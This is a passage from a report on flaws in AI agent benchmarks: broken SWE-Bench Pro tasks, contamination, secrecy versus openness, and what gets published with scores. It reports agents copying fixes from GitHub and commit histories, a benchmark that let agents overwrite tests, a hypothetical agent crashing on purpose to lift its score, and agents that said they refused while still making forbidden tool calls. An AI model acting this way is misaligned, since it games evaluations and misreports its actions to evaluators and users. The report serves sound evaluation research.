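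The ranking was fairly stable because a task that rejects nearly every solution lowers all scores by about the same amount. Such faults distort comparisons across versions more. A company that compared its new model's score on version 2.1 with a competitor's score on 2.0 would gain about 4 points, on average, from the repairs alone.

Outsiders can also disagree about how to repair a task. When a test required something the instructions didn't mention, Z.ai added the requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because stating the requirement can give away part of the answer. They kept Z.ai's repair for only four of its 11 tasks.

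### How much of SWE-Bench Pro is broken?

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Over eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit that estimated about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

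The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks). In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

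The most common faults fell into four types. Some tests required code details that the instructions never specified. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably guess, and others suggested the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete work pass.

Models can pass some broken tasks. A model with an 80.3% pass rate passed 587 tasks. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it passed at least 105. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Some models also copied answers. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

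OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people judge a benchmark that ranks its models, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit came out alongside the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. But because the tasks are public, nobody has to rely on OpenAI's word. Two later audits also found many faults:

| Who audited | What they counted | Public tasks affected |
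|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, software engineers | Broken tasks | 249 (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that demand unstated details | 258 (35%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 (66%) |

The third row comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026). The paper asked two language models whether every reasonable fix would pass each task's tests, and counted a task only when both answered no. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones.

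The last row comes from the benchmark's operator. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision led by Scale AI, for which 23 engineers worked 404 hours. If an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had never seen the original had to solve the task from the new text. The revised benchmark keeps 642 tasks.

The figure of 66% makes the original benchmark sound worse than it probably was. For 223 of the 480 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the grader from running far more tests than it needed. Excluding those leaves 257 tasks, or 35% of the benchmark, which is close to the other estimates. Some of the 223 changes still mattered, because the unnecessary tests had caused crashes and timeouts that could make a correct solution fail.

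Dan and colleagues also found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, a serious problem that repairing individual tasks could not fix. With GitHub blocked, the model could solve only 237 of those 351.

### When errors do change the ranking

On SWE-bench Verified, the leading entries are close together, so errors in the tests could easily change their order. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 of the 500 tasks for overly strict tests. They had a language model loosen those tests, then re-graded 2,186 failed solutions from the top 30 entries, and 61% passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each entry's total, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, so the gap between two entries could change by up to 5.4 percentage points.

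Some of the solutions that passed the loosened tests were probably wrong. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the same model to loosen tests that seemed fair, 29% of the failed solutions passed those too. They also re-graded only failures, so they could not find wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has the same limitation, since all 150 stored rollouts it examined had been scored as failures.

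The SWE-ABS project looked for wrong solutions that had passed. Its stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the solutions that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from the same group of leading entries. According to Aggarwal and Hu, all 30 entries changed rank. Terminal-Bench's ranking was more stable, partly because its 19 agents ranged from weak to very strong, so an error of a few points couldn't reverse a gap of 30 points.

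### An earlier review of ten benchmarks

Many of these problems were already familiar in 2025, when Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers the tasks, the grading and the way a benchmark reports its results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found faults in the tasks of seven and in the grading of seven. All ten had shortcomings in their reporting, and eight failed to acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. Where they could, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect:

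| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when the customer's request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement | Scores about 31 points too high |
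| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| WebArena | The grader accepts some empty or padded answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

The SWE-Lancer result, which looks the most alarming, describes what a cheating agent could do and doesn't mean that any published score was wrong. The KernelBench and OSWorld results are better evidence of actual errors, because Zhu and colleagues measured them on the work of real systems.

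### Do closed benchmarks have fewer errors?

Zhu and colleagues chose all ten benchmarks from an open-source list, and every other audit here also depended on public tasks or rollouts, so this long list of faults doesn't show that closed benchmarks are better. Suppose an open benchmark and a closed one each have 30 broken tasks. Outsiders find 20 in the open benchmark and publish them, while the closed benchmark's operator finds ten and fixes them without telling anyone. The public then knows of 20 faults in the open benchmark and none in the closed one.

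The little evidence that exists doesn't favour closed benchmarks. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, which is closed, compared with the 31% of tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench. One closed benchmark is far too small a sample to give a typical error rate, and these two test very different skills, but FrontierMath does show that secret problems can still contain errors.

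Openness doesn't guarantee repairs either. HAL's doubled costs stayed on the leaderboard after the team confirmed the error, and regex-log remained unchanged in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* attributes much of the delay to incentives. Benchmark builders want leading AI companies to adopt their work, so they are reluctant to publicize its flaws, and users don't want to compare results across many versions. Operators of closed benchmarks have the same reasons to stay quiet about flaws, and outsiders are less likely to report them.

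### Could the operators have found these errors themselves?

The operators could in principle have found nearly all the errors, because they had every file that the outsiders used. Some should have been easy to catch. HAL's team had removed the duplicate log entries when it prepared rollouts for its own analysis, but the code that added up the costs still counted the duplicates. Counting the graded conversations would have revealed the Generalist's problem.

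HAL's internal checks did catch another problem. In December 2025 the team removed a third harness from the airline leaderboard after discovering that the examples it showed to models included tasks from the test. Zhu and colleagues also describe how trial runs can reveal faults before a benchmark is finished. While testing CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they noticed that agents consistently passed one type of attack. The agents had an unintended shortcut, and removing it lowered their success rate by 10%.

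Twelve of the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks had faults because something changed after their release. The maintainers could have found most of these faults by regularly rerunning the reference solutions, but not by inspecting the original tasks more carefully.

Test writers also struggle to predict every valid solution to a task. Human experts had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, yet OpenAI later found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. Its o3 model had often failed those tasks, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Reviewers are more likely to notice an overly strict test once a strong agent has produced a good solution that fails it, and such agents may not exist when the benchmark is released.

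Language models have made these reviews much cheaper for both operators and outsiders, but people still need to check the results. Buchanan and colleagues tried their model-assisted audit on 34 randomly chosen tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index. It flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of them. The reviewers also found several faults that the audit missed, including a wrong reference answer.

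Errors caused by combinations of software are the hardest for a benchmark's operator to find. The missing utility in Terminal-Bench's containers caused trouble only for people who ran Claude Code in them, and τ²-bench's re-grading command failed only on files from an agent it didn't recognise. Liu argues that each piece of software was reasonable on its own, so a review of any one of them would probably have found nothing wrong. Outsiders help find these errors because they try harnesses and files that the operator never tested.

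Scale AI's revision of SWE-Bench Pro shows that a determined operator can still do a lot without outside help. But the revision covered only the public tasks, and outsiders can't check how many faults remain in the private ones.

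## Which parts of a benchmark should stay secret?

Outsiders found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks, but AI developers can collect the same files as training data. When test tasks or answers get into a model's training data (contamination), the model may remember a solution instead of working it out. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Both raise scores without making the agent better at new work, and both can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

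### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company stopped because of faulty tests and because leading models had learned some of the answers.

The company noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

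OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out details, and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

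This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. Ganhotra (2026) also points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its findings for each task. The Decoder notes that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are, so OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive.

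### How much does exposure raise a score?

Researchers can measure the effect by disguising the tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing its behavior. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Four models scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised tasks.

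The disguise could have made the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues also tried it on tasks created after the models' release. On those tasks, the disguise made the agents take more steps but didn't lower their scores. This is good evidence that familiarity had raised the original scores. But some of that familiarity is useful in real work, because a programmer who knows Django well is better at fixing it. Memory of the test itself probably explains only part of the drop in scores.

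Some of the memorization seems specific to the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but up to 53% of the time elsewhere.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, tested contamination by training small models on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near the baseline, and at around 100 copies they jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared, so the models had memorised the test without learning the mathematics. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so 100 copies isn't a safe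 threshold for leading models.

Contamination can distort rankings if it raises some models' scores more than others. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use with 500 public and 500 private tasks, suggests that this may happen. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, compared with 4.8 points for Anthropic's. Using the public tasks instead of the private ones would therefore shift the comparison by an average of 3.6 points in favour of OpenAI's models. The paper treats these gaps as a warning sign rather than proof of memorisation, because the number of models is small and the two sets of tasks may suit different models.

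New public benchmarks may be less affected by contamination. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' solutions with its reference solutions and didn't find the near-identical copies that verbatim memory would produce. This doesn't rule out subtler contamination, which may also become more likely as more models train on data collected after the tasks' release.

### Looking up the answer

Even a model that has never seen a task can find the solution if the environment allows it. At the coding company Cursor, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Opus 4.8 Max. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history. Cursor then removed that history and blocked internet access except for installing software packages:

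| Model | Normal conditions | Answers out of reach | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The score of an older model, Opus 4.6, fell by less than one point.

Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved most of the tasks it looked up without help. It solved about 55% of all tasks after looking them up (63% of 87.1%), but blocking lookups lowered its score by only 14 points. If its other results stayed the same, it solved about three-quarters of those tasks without lookups. In Scale AI's experiment with GitHub blocked, the comparable figure was about two-thirds.

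The lookups still changed comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under normal conditions and by 6.0 when the models couldn't access the answers, both at maximum reasoning effort. Composer 2.5 went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind it.

Cursor has an interest in these results because it sells Composer, which competes with the other models, and prefers tests built from non-public code, such as its own CursorBench. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the finding more believable. Jain adds that the size of the effect depends on the prompts, and that Cursor used containers from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later project history.

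The risk that agents will look up answers during a test is a weaker argument for secrecy than contamination of training data, because an evaluator can often block the internet and leave the tasks public. This doesn't work for agents whose job is to search the web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on six sets of medical questions. On one set, it found a page containing both the question and the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Switching off its search tool lowered its score on that set from 87.3% to 72.5%, but this also took away legitimate evidence. The researchers estimated that leaked answers inflated scores by up to 4%. For such agents, hiding the tasks makes more sense than blocking the web.

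The strongest argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. OpenAI recommends protecting test files with passwords and marking them with canary strings, unusual pieces of text that help developers find the files and remove them from training data. But this relies on every developer being careful, and even careful developers can miss a copied or reworded task that has lost its marker. A task never shown to outsiders doesn't need this care. According to the description of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, contamination becomes "impossible by design" if benchmarks are private and their operators keep refreshing them.

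But full secrecy also removes outside checks. Ganhotra gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI announced with a score of 73.1% on a test named "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI disclosed nothing about the test's composition.

### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise: keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. The content includes the questions, the answers, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and the method of averaging. The design covers the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

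One argument for keeping content private is based on viewing a benchmark as a game in which the operator sets a test and the developer then decides how to prepare for it. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies games like this, in which people can make an effort to change themselves to get a better result from a classifier. Braverman and Garg (2020) showed that the classifier needs some randomness to achieve the best balance between its accuracy and the effort people make.

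A hidden test set that changes at random keeps developers from knowing which tasks their agents will face. Developers who know which 100 tasks an operator will use can train on those tasks. But if the operator draws the 100 from a hidden pool of 10,000, developers have to prepare for the whole pool, and the easiest way to do that may be to build a better agent.

The second argument comes from contract theory, which studies how to reward people for their work. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between debugging and documentation, and each unit adds one point to the score for the skill it is spent on. If the operator announces weights of 80% for debugging and 20% for documentation, the developer should spend all ten units on debugging, for a weighted score of 8.

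Now suppose the operator says it will toss a coin to decide which skill gets the 80%. A developer that puts all its effort into debugging will score 8 or 2, for an average of 5, while an even split guarantees 5. A developer that dislikes risk will therefore work on both skills. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) showed that a scheme like this can beat the best transparent one if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the operator does.

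Other results in the same literature count against secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a classifier can make it less accurate, especially if its designer doesn't know what people believe about it. They call this the "price of opacity". Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that when groups pool their experience to work out a hidden rule, some can learn more than others. On a benchmark, a company that tests many private variants could learn more about the hidden tasks than a university that tests one.

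Even the favourable results require uncertainty only while the developer is preparing. After the developer submits its model and the coin is flipped, the operator can publish the weights with the score.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates making benchmarks private in a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks, and users with different needs. Secrecy narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three mainly tested medical knowledge, but its hidden version gave more weight to reasoning, at which the developers' models were better, so their scores rose although the models were no more useful.

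The researchers had built this difference in weights into the simulation, and it accounted for over 90% of the effect in the runs where they could separate the causes. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether secrecy discourages developers from gaming a test. It does illustrate a danger of private content, since hidden tasks may not match the public description of what the benchmark measures.

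### Five examples of partial secrecy

Truong and colleagues compare five tests:

| Test | Mostly hidden | Mostly public |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college entrance exam | Questions in current use | Test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Images | Procedures, error measures and detailed reports |
| SEAL | Tasks and scoring thresholds | Broad subject areas and general method |
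| Chatbot Arena | Future prompts, which users write as they go | Rating formula and voting data |
| HELM | Some medical questions | Nearly everything else, including outputs and scoring code |

The SAT and NIST's tests come closest to the proposal, but questions are harder to keep secret from an AI company that runs its model on its own servers, because the company receives a complete copy of every question. A student can memorise only a few exam questions. NIST has companies submit their face recognition software so that it doesn't have to send them the images, but AI companies rarely hand over their best models.

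HELM accepts the risk of contamination so that anyone can check its results. SEAL makes the opposite choice.

Truong and colleagues draw their most questionable lesson from Arena. They argue that developers can optimise for Arena's rating formula because it is public, and conclude that operators should also hide "aggregation rules and reporting protocols". But Arena's best-documented problem was that developers could test many model variants and publish only the best score. They can do this without knowing the formula, and publishing the number of variants tested would help readers far more than hiding the formula.

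### Can an operator publish the scoring rule?

Taken literally, the proposal would let a leaderboard describe its design as public while keeping private how it defines success and how it treats crashed runs. Readers need both rules, because either can change which agent ranks first. Truong and colleagues also list scoring criteria among the things to publish, so they aren't consistent about this.

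It would be better to separate the rules that apply to every task from the information about particular tasks. For the date-library bug in the first section, the division would look like this:

| Part | Example | Gives the answer away? |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Every test must pass, a timeout counts as a failure, and the score averages five attempts | No |
| General grading software | Code that starts a clean container and runs the tests | No |
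| Tests for this task | One year after 29 February 2024 must be 28 February 2025 | Yes |
| Reference solution | The repaired function | Yes |

Publishing the first two would barely weaken protection against memorisation and lookup, which both require information about a particular task. The last two should stay hidden for as long as the task is in use, as should a list of facts that a judge model must find in an answer, or the correct final state of a database.

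A developer might still exploit a badly chosen rule. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and leaves crashed runs out of the average, and an agent can solve 60 of the tasks. If the agent can recognise 20 of the tasks it will fail and crashes on them on purpose, its score rises from 60% to 75% (60/80). Hiding the rule would make this trick harder to discover, but the trick would no longer work if the benchmark counted such crashes as failures. The operator can re-run any attempt that its own servers interrupted.

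Publishing the grading software also helps outsiders find weaknesses like the one in τ-bench that rewarded an agent for doing nothing. An agent might stumble on such a weakness even if its developer has never seen the code.

Language-model judges are a harder case because a developer who knows which model will judge an agent, and with what prompt, can train the agent to write in a style that the judge prefers. An operator could announce several possible judges in advance, pick one at random, and publish the choice with the score.

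A benchmark can publish its rules while keeping its tasks secret. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract puzzles and games, publishes its testing code, model settings and rules but keeps its main test sets private. In its first two benchmarks, every answer is a grid, so the same program can check them all, and its code reveals nothing about particular puzzles. Coding benchmarks need separate tests for each task, so their operators have to hide more.

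### Between open and closed

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists several levels of access between fully public and fully closed, such as releasing the questions without the answers. That doesn't protect a coding task taken from GitHub, because the project has already published its fix. Four other arrangements are more promising for agent benchmarks:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
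|---|---|---|
| Public practice tasks and a hidden test set | The grader and the style of the tasks | The hidden tasks may be harder or have more faults |
| Rotating tasks | Little, unless the operator publishes old tasks | Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable |
| Delayed release | All the tasks, after they retire | Faults can distort rankings until then |
| Access under agreement | All the tasks, but only for approved people | Readers have to trust the inspectors |

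Public practice tasks let developers connect their agents properly and let outsiders test the grader. Comparing scores on the public and hidden tasks can also reveal contamination, but only if the two sets are equally hard. When ARC Prize verifies an outside entry, it requires the public and hidden scores to agree within 10 points on its first benchmark, 3 on its second and 15 on its third. The limits differ because the public tasks are easier than the hidden ones in the first benchmark and harder in the third. An operator can make the sets about equally hard by writing all the tasks first and then splitting them at random.

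Rotating tasks limits how long a leaked task stays useful. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year. Some coding benchmarks continually add recent bug reports to test a model on tasks created after its release. Chen and colleagues object that these collections are small and cover only some types of problem. Operators also can't compare old scores directly with new ones, so they have to re-run older models while the developers still offer them.

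Delayed release is the only one of the four that eventually lets anyone inspect everything. Suppose a benchmark has 300 hidden tasks, and every six months its operator publishes the 100 oldest and replaces them. Each task is used for 18 months, after which outsiders can read its tests, re-grade stored attempts and report faults, and the operator can correct past rankings. The operator would have to write 200 tasks a year, and reviewing them would take 600 hours at Terminal-Bench's average of three hours per task. This would be expensive, but the operator of a benchmark that companies use to advertise their models should be able to raise the money.

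Before the secret tasks are released, inspectors could examine them under an agreement not to reveal them, but could publish the number of faults they found. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarks, recognised that somebody has to check the quality of tasks that the public can't see. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that without such access, the curator alone controls the tasks and the scoring. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods, but they don't review every result.

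### Hidden tasks on a company's servers

None of these arrangements hides the tasks from a company whose model is tested on its own servers. The harness has to send each task to the model in readable form, along with the files the agent opens and the output of its commands. The company can therefore see every task after a single run. It doesn't receive the hidden tests or reference solutions, but its model may have produced correct answers, and its engineers could write their own.

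This leak can't help the model under test, which has already finished training, but it can help the company's next model. The first test on a fresh set of tasks is therefore the most trustworthy. SEAL normally ranks a model only if its developer hasn't seen the prompts before. This rule makes sense given the risk of leaks, but it means the operator can use each task only once per company. Without such a rule, the companies an operator tests most often may gain an advantage.

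ARC Prize requires every company it tests to agree by contract not to retain any data, and it leaves web search off because a model's search queries could reveal the tasks. It still calls the test set it uses for these companies "semi-private" because it accepts that some information may leak. It also has a fully private set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "theoretically free from leakage". But systems run on that set without internet access, so ARC Prize can't use it to test the models most readers want to compare, such as GPT and Claude, which run on their developers' servers.

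Contracts also depend on the companies' policies. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private prompts from Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's new data retention policy. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), however, included results for an Anthropic model on semi-private tasks.

A technical solution is to run the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The evaluator and the company send encrypted data to the enclave, so neither sees the other's secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Double Blind Evals*, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and safety-test prompts that no model had processed before.

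The pilot still required some trust in Google. The evaluators couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was running the right software. The pilot's prompts asked for harmful content and didn't involve long tasks with tools. An agent benchmark would also have to protect the containers and every exchange with them, because a single log file could reveal the task.

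## What should be published with a score?

An operator can keep its tasks secret and still publish its settings, scoring rule and failed runs. These details are often missing even for public benchmarks. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The scores came from different harnesses, and it was no longer clear which version of the official harness had produced one of them. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't decide which score to cite.

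They then audited twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older static ones such as MMLU, where a model gives a single answer to each question. On each of five fields, a paper got 1 if it and its public code disclosed the details, 0.5 if they disclosed some, and 0 if they disclosed none. The overall score is the plain average of the fields that apply.

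| Field | Details the auditor looked for | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, exact tasks, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, container image | 0.44 | n/a |
| Model settings | Model, sampling, attempts per task, run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
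| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The SWE-bench paper, for example, scored 0.5 for identity because it gives the number of tasks but no version of the data or the grader. It scored another 0.5 for model settings and 0 for the other three fields, so its average is 0.20. AgentBench, a set of eight environments, scored highest among the agent benchmarks at 0.70, partly because its paper counts failures by type, such as invalid actions.

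None of the eight agent papers reports what it cost to run the models, so readers can't tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or an expensive search over hundreds of attempts.

Most of the gap between agent and static benchmarks comes from cost and benchmark identity. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which static benchmarks don't have, pulls the agent average down, but leaving it out would lower that average slightly, to 0.36.

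### Tags and digests

None of the eight agent papers got full marks for the harness, because none identified its container image precisely enough. An image is the stored set of files from which a container starts. Several papers identify theirs by a tag, such as "osworld-env:latest". A tag is a label that its owner can move to a different image at any time. If the maintainers upload a new build in June under the same tag, anyone who repeats a March test in July will get different software without warning.

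A digest is a string of characters computed from the image's contents, so changing even one file produces a different digest. Anyone who downloads the image can recompute the digest and check that it matches the one in the report. MLE-Bench provides build instructions, which are less precise because they can produce a different image each time someone follows them.

Publishing a digest takes one line, but it covers only the container, so it wouldn't have protected the Terminal-Bench tasks that broke when something on the internet changed. Someone also has to keep the image available, because nobody can recover the files from the digest.

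### How reliable is the audit?

One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, and some of the scores look inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state that the models always picked their most likely next token and made one attempt per task. Both omit the run date and the name of the software that ran the open models, but SWE-bench got 0.5 for model settings and AgentBench got 1.

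The cost field has a similar problem. MBPP, one of the older benchmarks, got full marks for reporting what it cost to train its models, while SWE-bench got no marks for similar information. If MBPP also got no marks, the average for the older benchmarks would fall from 0.66 to 0.59. For OSWorld and MLE-Bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the code documentation, so those papers may disclose more than their scores of 0.30 suggest.

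Correcting these scores would still leave a clear gap between the two groups, but twelve hand-picked papers are too few to give an average for the whole field. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Companies that later publish scores on these benchmarks may disclose more or less.

A much larger survey suggests that later reports are no better. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the few settings needed to repeat each test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. On agent benchmarks, no result included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent. Both the developer and an outsider had published a score for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 17% of the basic settings on average, and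 the developers' contained none.

These figures may overstate the problem. The survey draws partly on automated copies of leaderboards, so a setting that a company mentions only in a footnote could count as missing.

### The rollout card

A list of settings helps someone re-run a test, but re-grading requires the attempts themselves. The rollout card, which Masters and colleagues used in their re-grading experiments, is a format for publishing both together. It has three main parts:

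| Part | What it would contain for the date-library bug | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored record | Each command and its output, the edited file, the time taken, any crash | Re-grade the attempt or study the agent's behaviour |
| Scoring rule | The version of the grading code, and how it treats crashes | Recompute the score or try another rule |
| List of omissions | "The score ignores time taken"; "we removed two files that contain passwords" | See which questions the published data can't answer |

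Scoring software can generate part of the list of omissions by logging which pieces of the record it reads. The researchers have to declare the rest.

The record consists of plain text files that software may add to but not overwrite, so a correction appears as a new line below the old one. Each card also has a hash, a fingerprint that lets a reader check whether anyone has altered the contents. Masters and colleagues built the format into their own software, but any other framework can produce it.

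Other researchers can also use stored attempts to answer new questions. GAP, a safety benchmark, tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Masters and colleagues examined 4,855 of its published attempts in which the agent's written reply was safe, and found that the agent had still made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of them (20.6%). In nearly all of those 1,002 attempts, the agent had told the user that it was refusing.

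A re-analysis of MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, found that the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful one 11,586. This comparison didn't require paying for any new runs. It doesn't show that extra discussion between agents causes failure, because hard tasks probably lead to both.

Few existing releases are detailed enough for this. Masters and colleagues published 21 archives in the new format, but only 11 contain full records of multi-step attempts. For most public agent results, they found only the final outputs.

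### Four checks on the evaluation software

A stored record can itself be wrong, as HAL's were. Liu proposes that leaderboards publish four things that would have exposed the errors in HAL and τ²-bench:

| Check | What to publish | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Graded fraction | The share of attempts on which the grader ran | Ungraded work that counts as failure |
| Cost from top-level records | A total that counts each model call once | Doubled costs |
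| Authorship | A label on each action: agent, simulated customer or grader | The grader's actions in the agent's record |
| Fixed grader version | The version behind each score, and every result that changes on re-grading | Scores from different graders in one column |

The graded fraction is the easiest of these to publish and probably the most useful. If HAL's table had included it, readers would have seen 98% for one harness and 51% for the other, and would have known that something was wrong, though not the cause. After Liu graded the missing conversations, 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among 27 runs reversed.

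The cost check uses only the outermost log entry for each model call, which already includes the tokens in the entries beneath it.

Labelling each action as the agent's or the grader's makes stored rollouts more dependable. Liu replayed the actions in HAL's records for tasks with at least two steps in the reference solution, and got the recorded result only 70% of the time. Removing the grader's actions raised this to 92%.

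A list of changed results can show more than the change in the total score. When Liu re-graded 800 airline conversations under τ²-bench's new criteria, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, so the changes partly cancelled out in the models' scores.

A score can be wrong even if it passes all four checks. A grader can run on every attempt and still reward an agent for doing nothing, as τ-bench's did.

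### What a version number can tell users

Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to tell people what to do with old results:

| Number that changes | Typical changes | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | New tasks, reworded instructions, different tools, more memory or time | Re-run the agent |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Fairer tests, closed loopholes, an adjusted judge model | Re-grade stored attempts |
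| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, repairs to an unreliable reference solution, fixed versions of outside software | Keep |

The August 2026 release would have been numbered 3.1 under the old convention, which reserved whole numbers for sequels. The maintainers admit that users may find the new numbering confusing at first. The release removed eight tasks: two were too easy for current models, two made models refuse, two had public solutions, and two had quality or compatibility problems.

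Terminal-Bench's versioning scheme would have helped users of τ²-bench. Release 1.0.1 of τ²-bench contained the new grading code that moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Under Terminal-Bench's rules, a change like that can't be released by raising only the third number of the version.

Maintainers still have to judge which kind of change they are making. Terminal-Bench treats pinning the version of an outside software package as harmless, but if the package had already changed between two earlier runs, the results of those runs may not be comparable. The benchmark's version number also doesn't show how far scores moved, so a list of changed results is still useful.

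### What to open and what to protect

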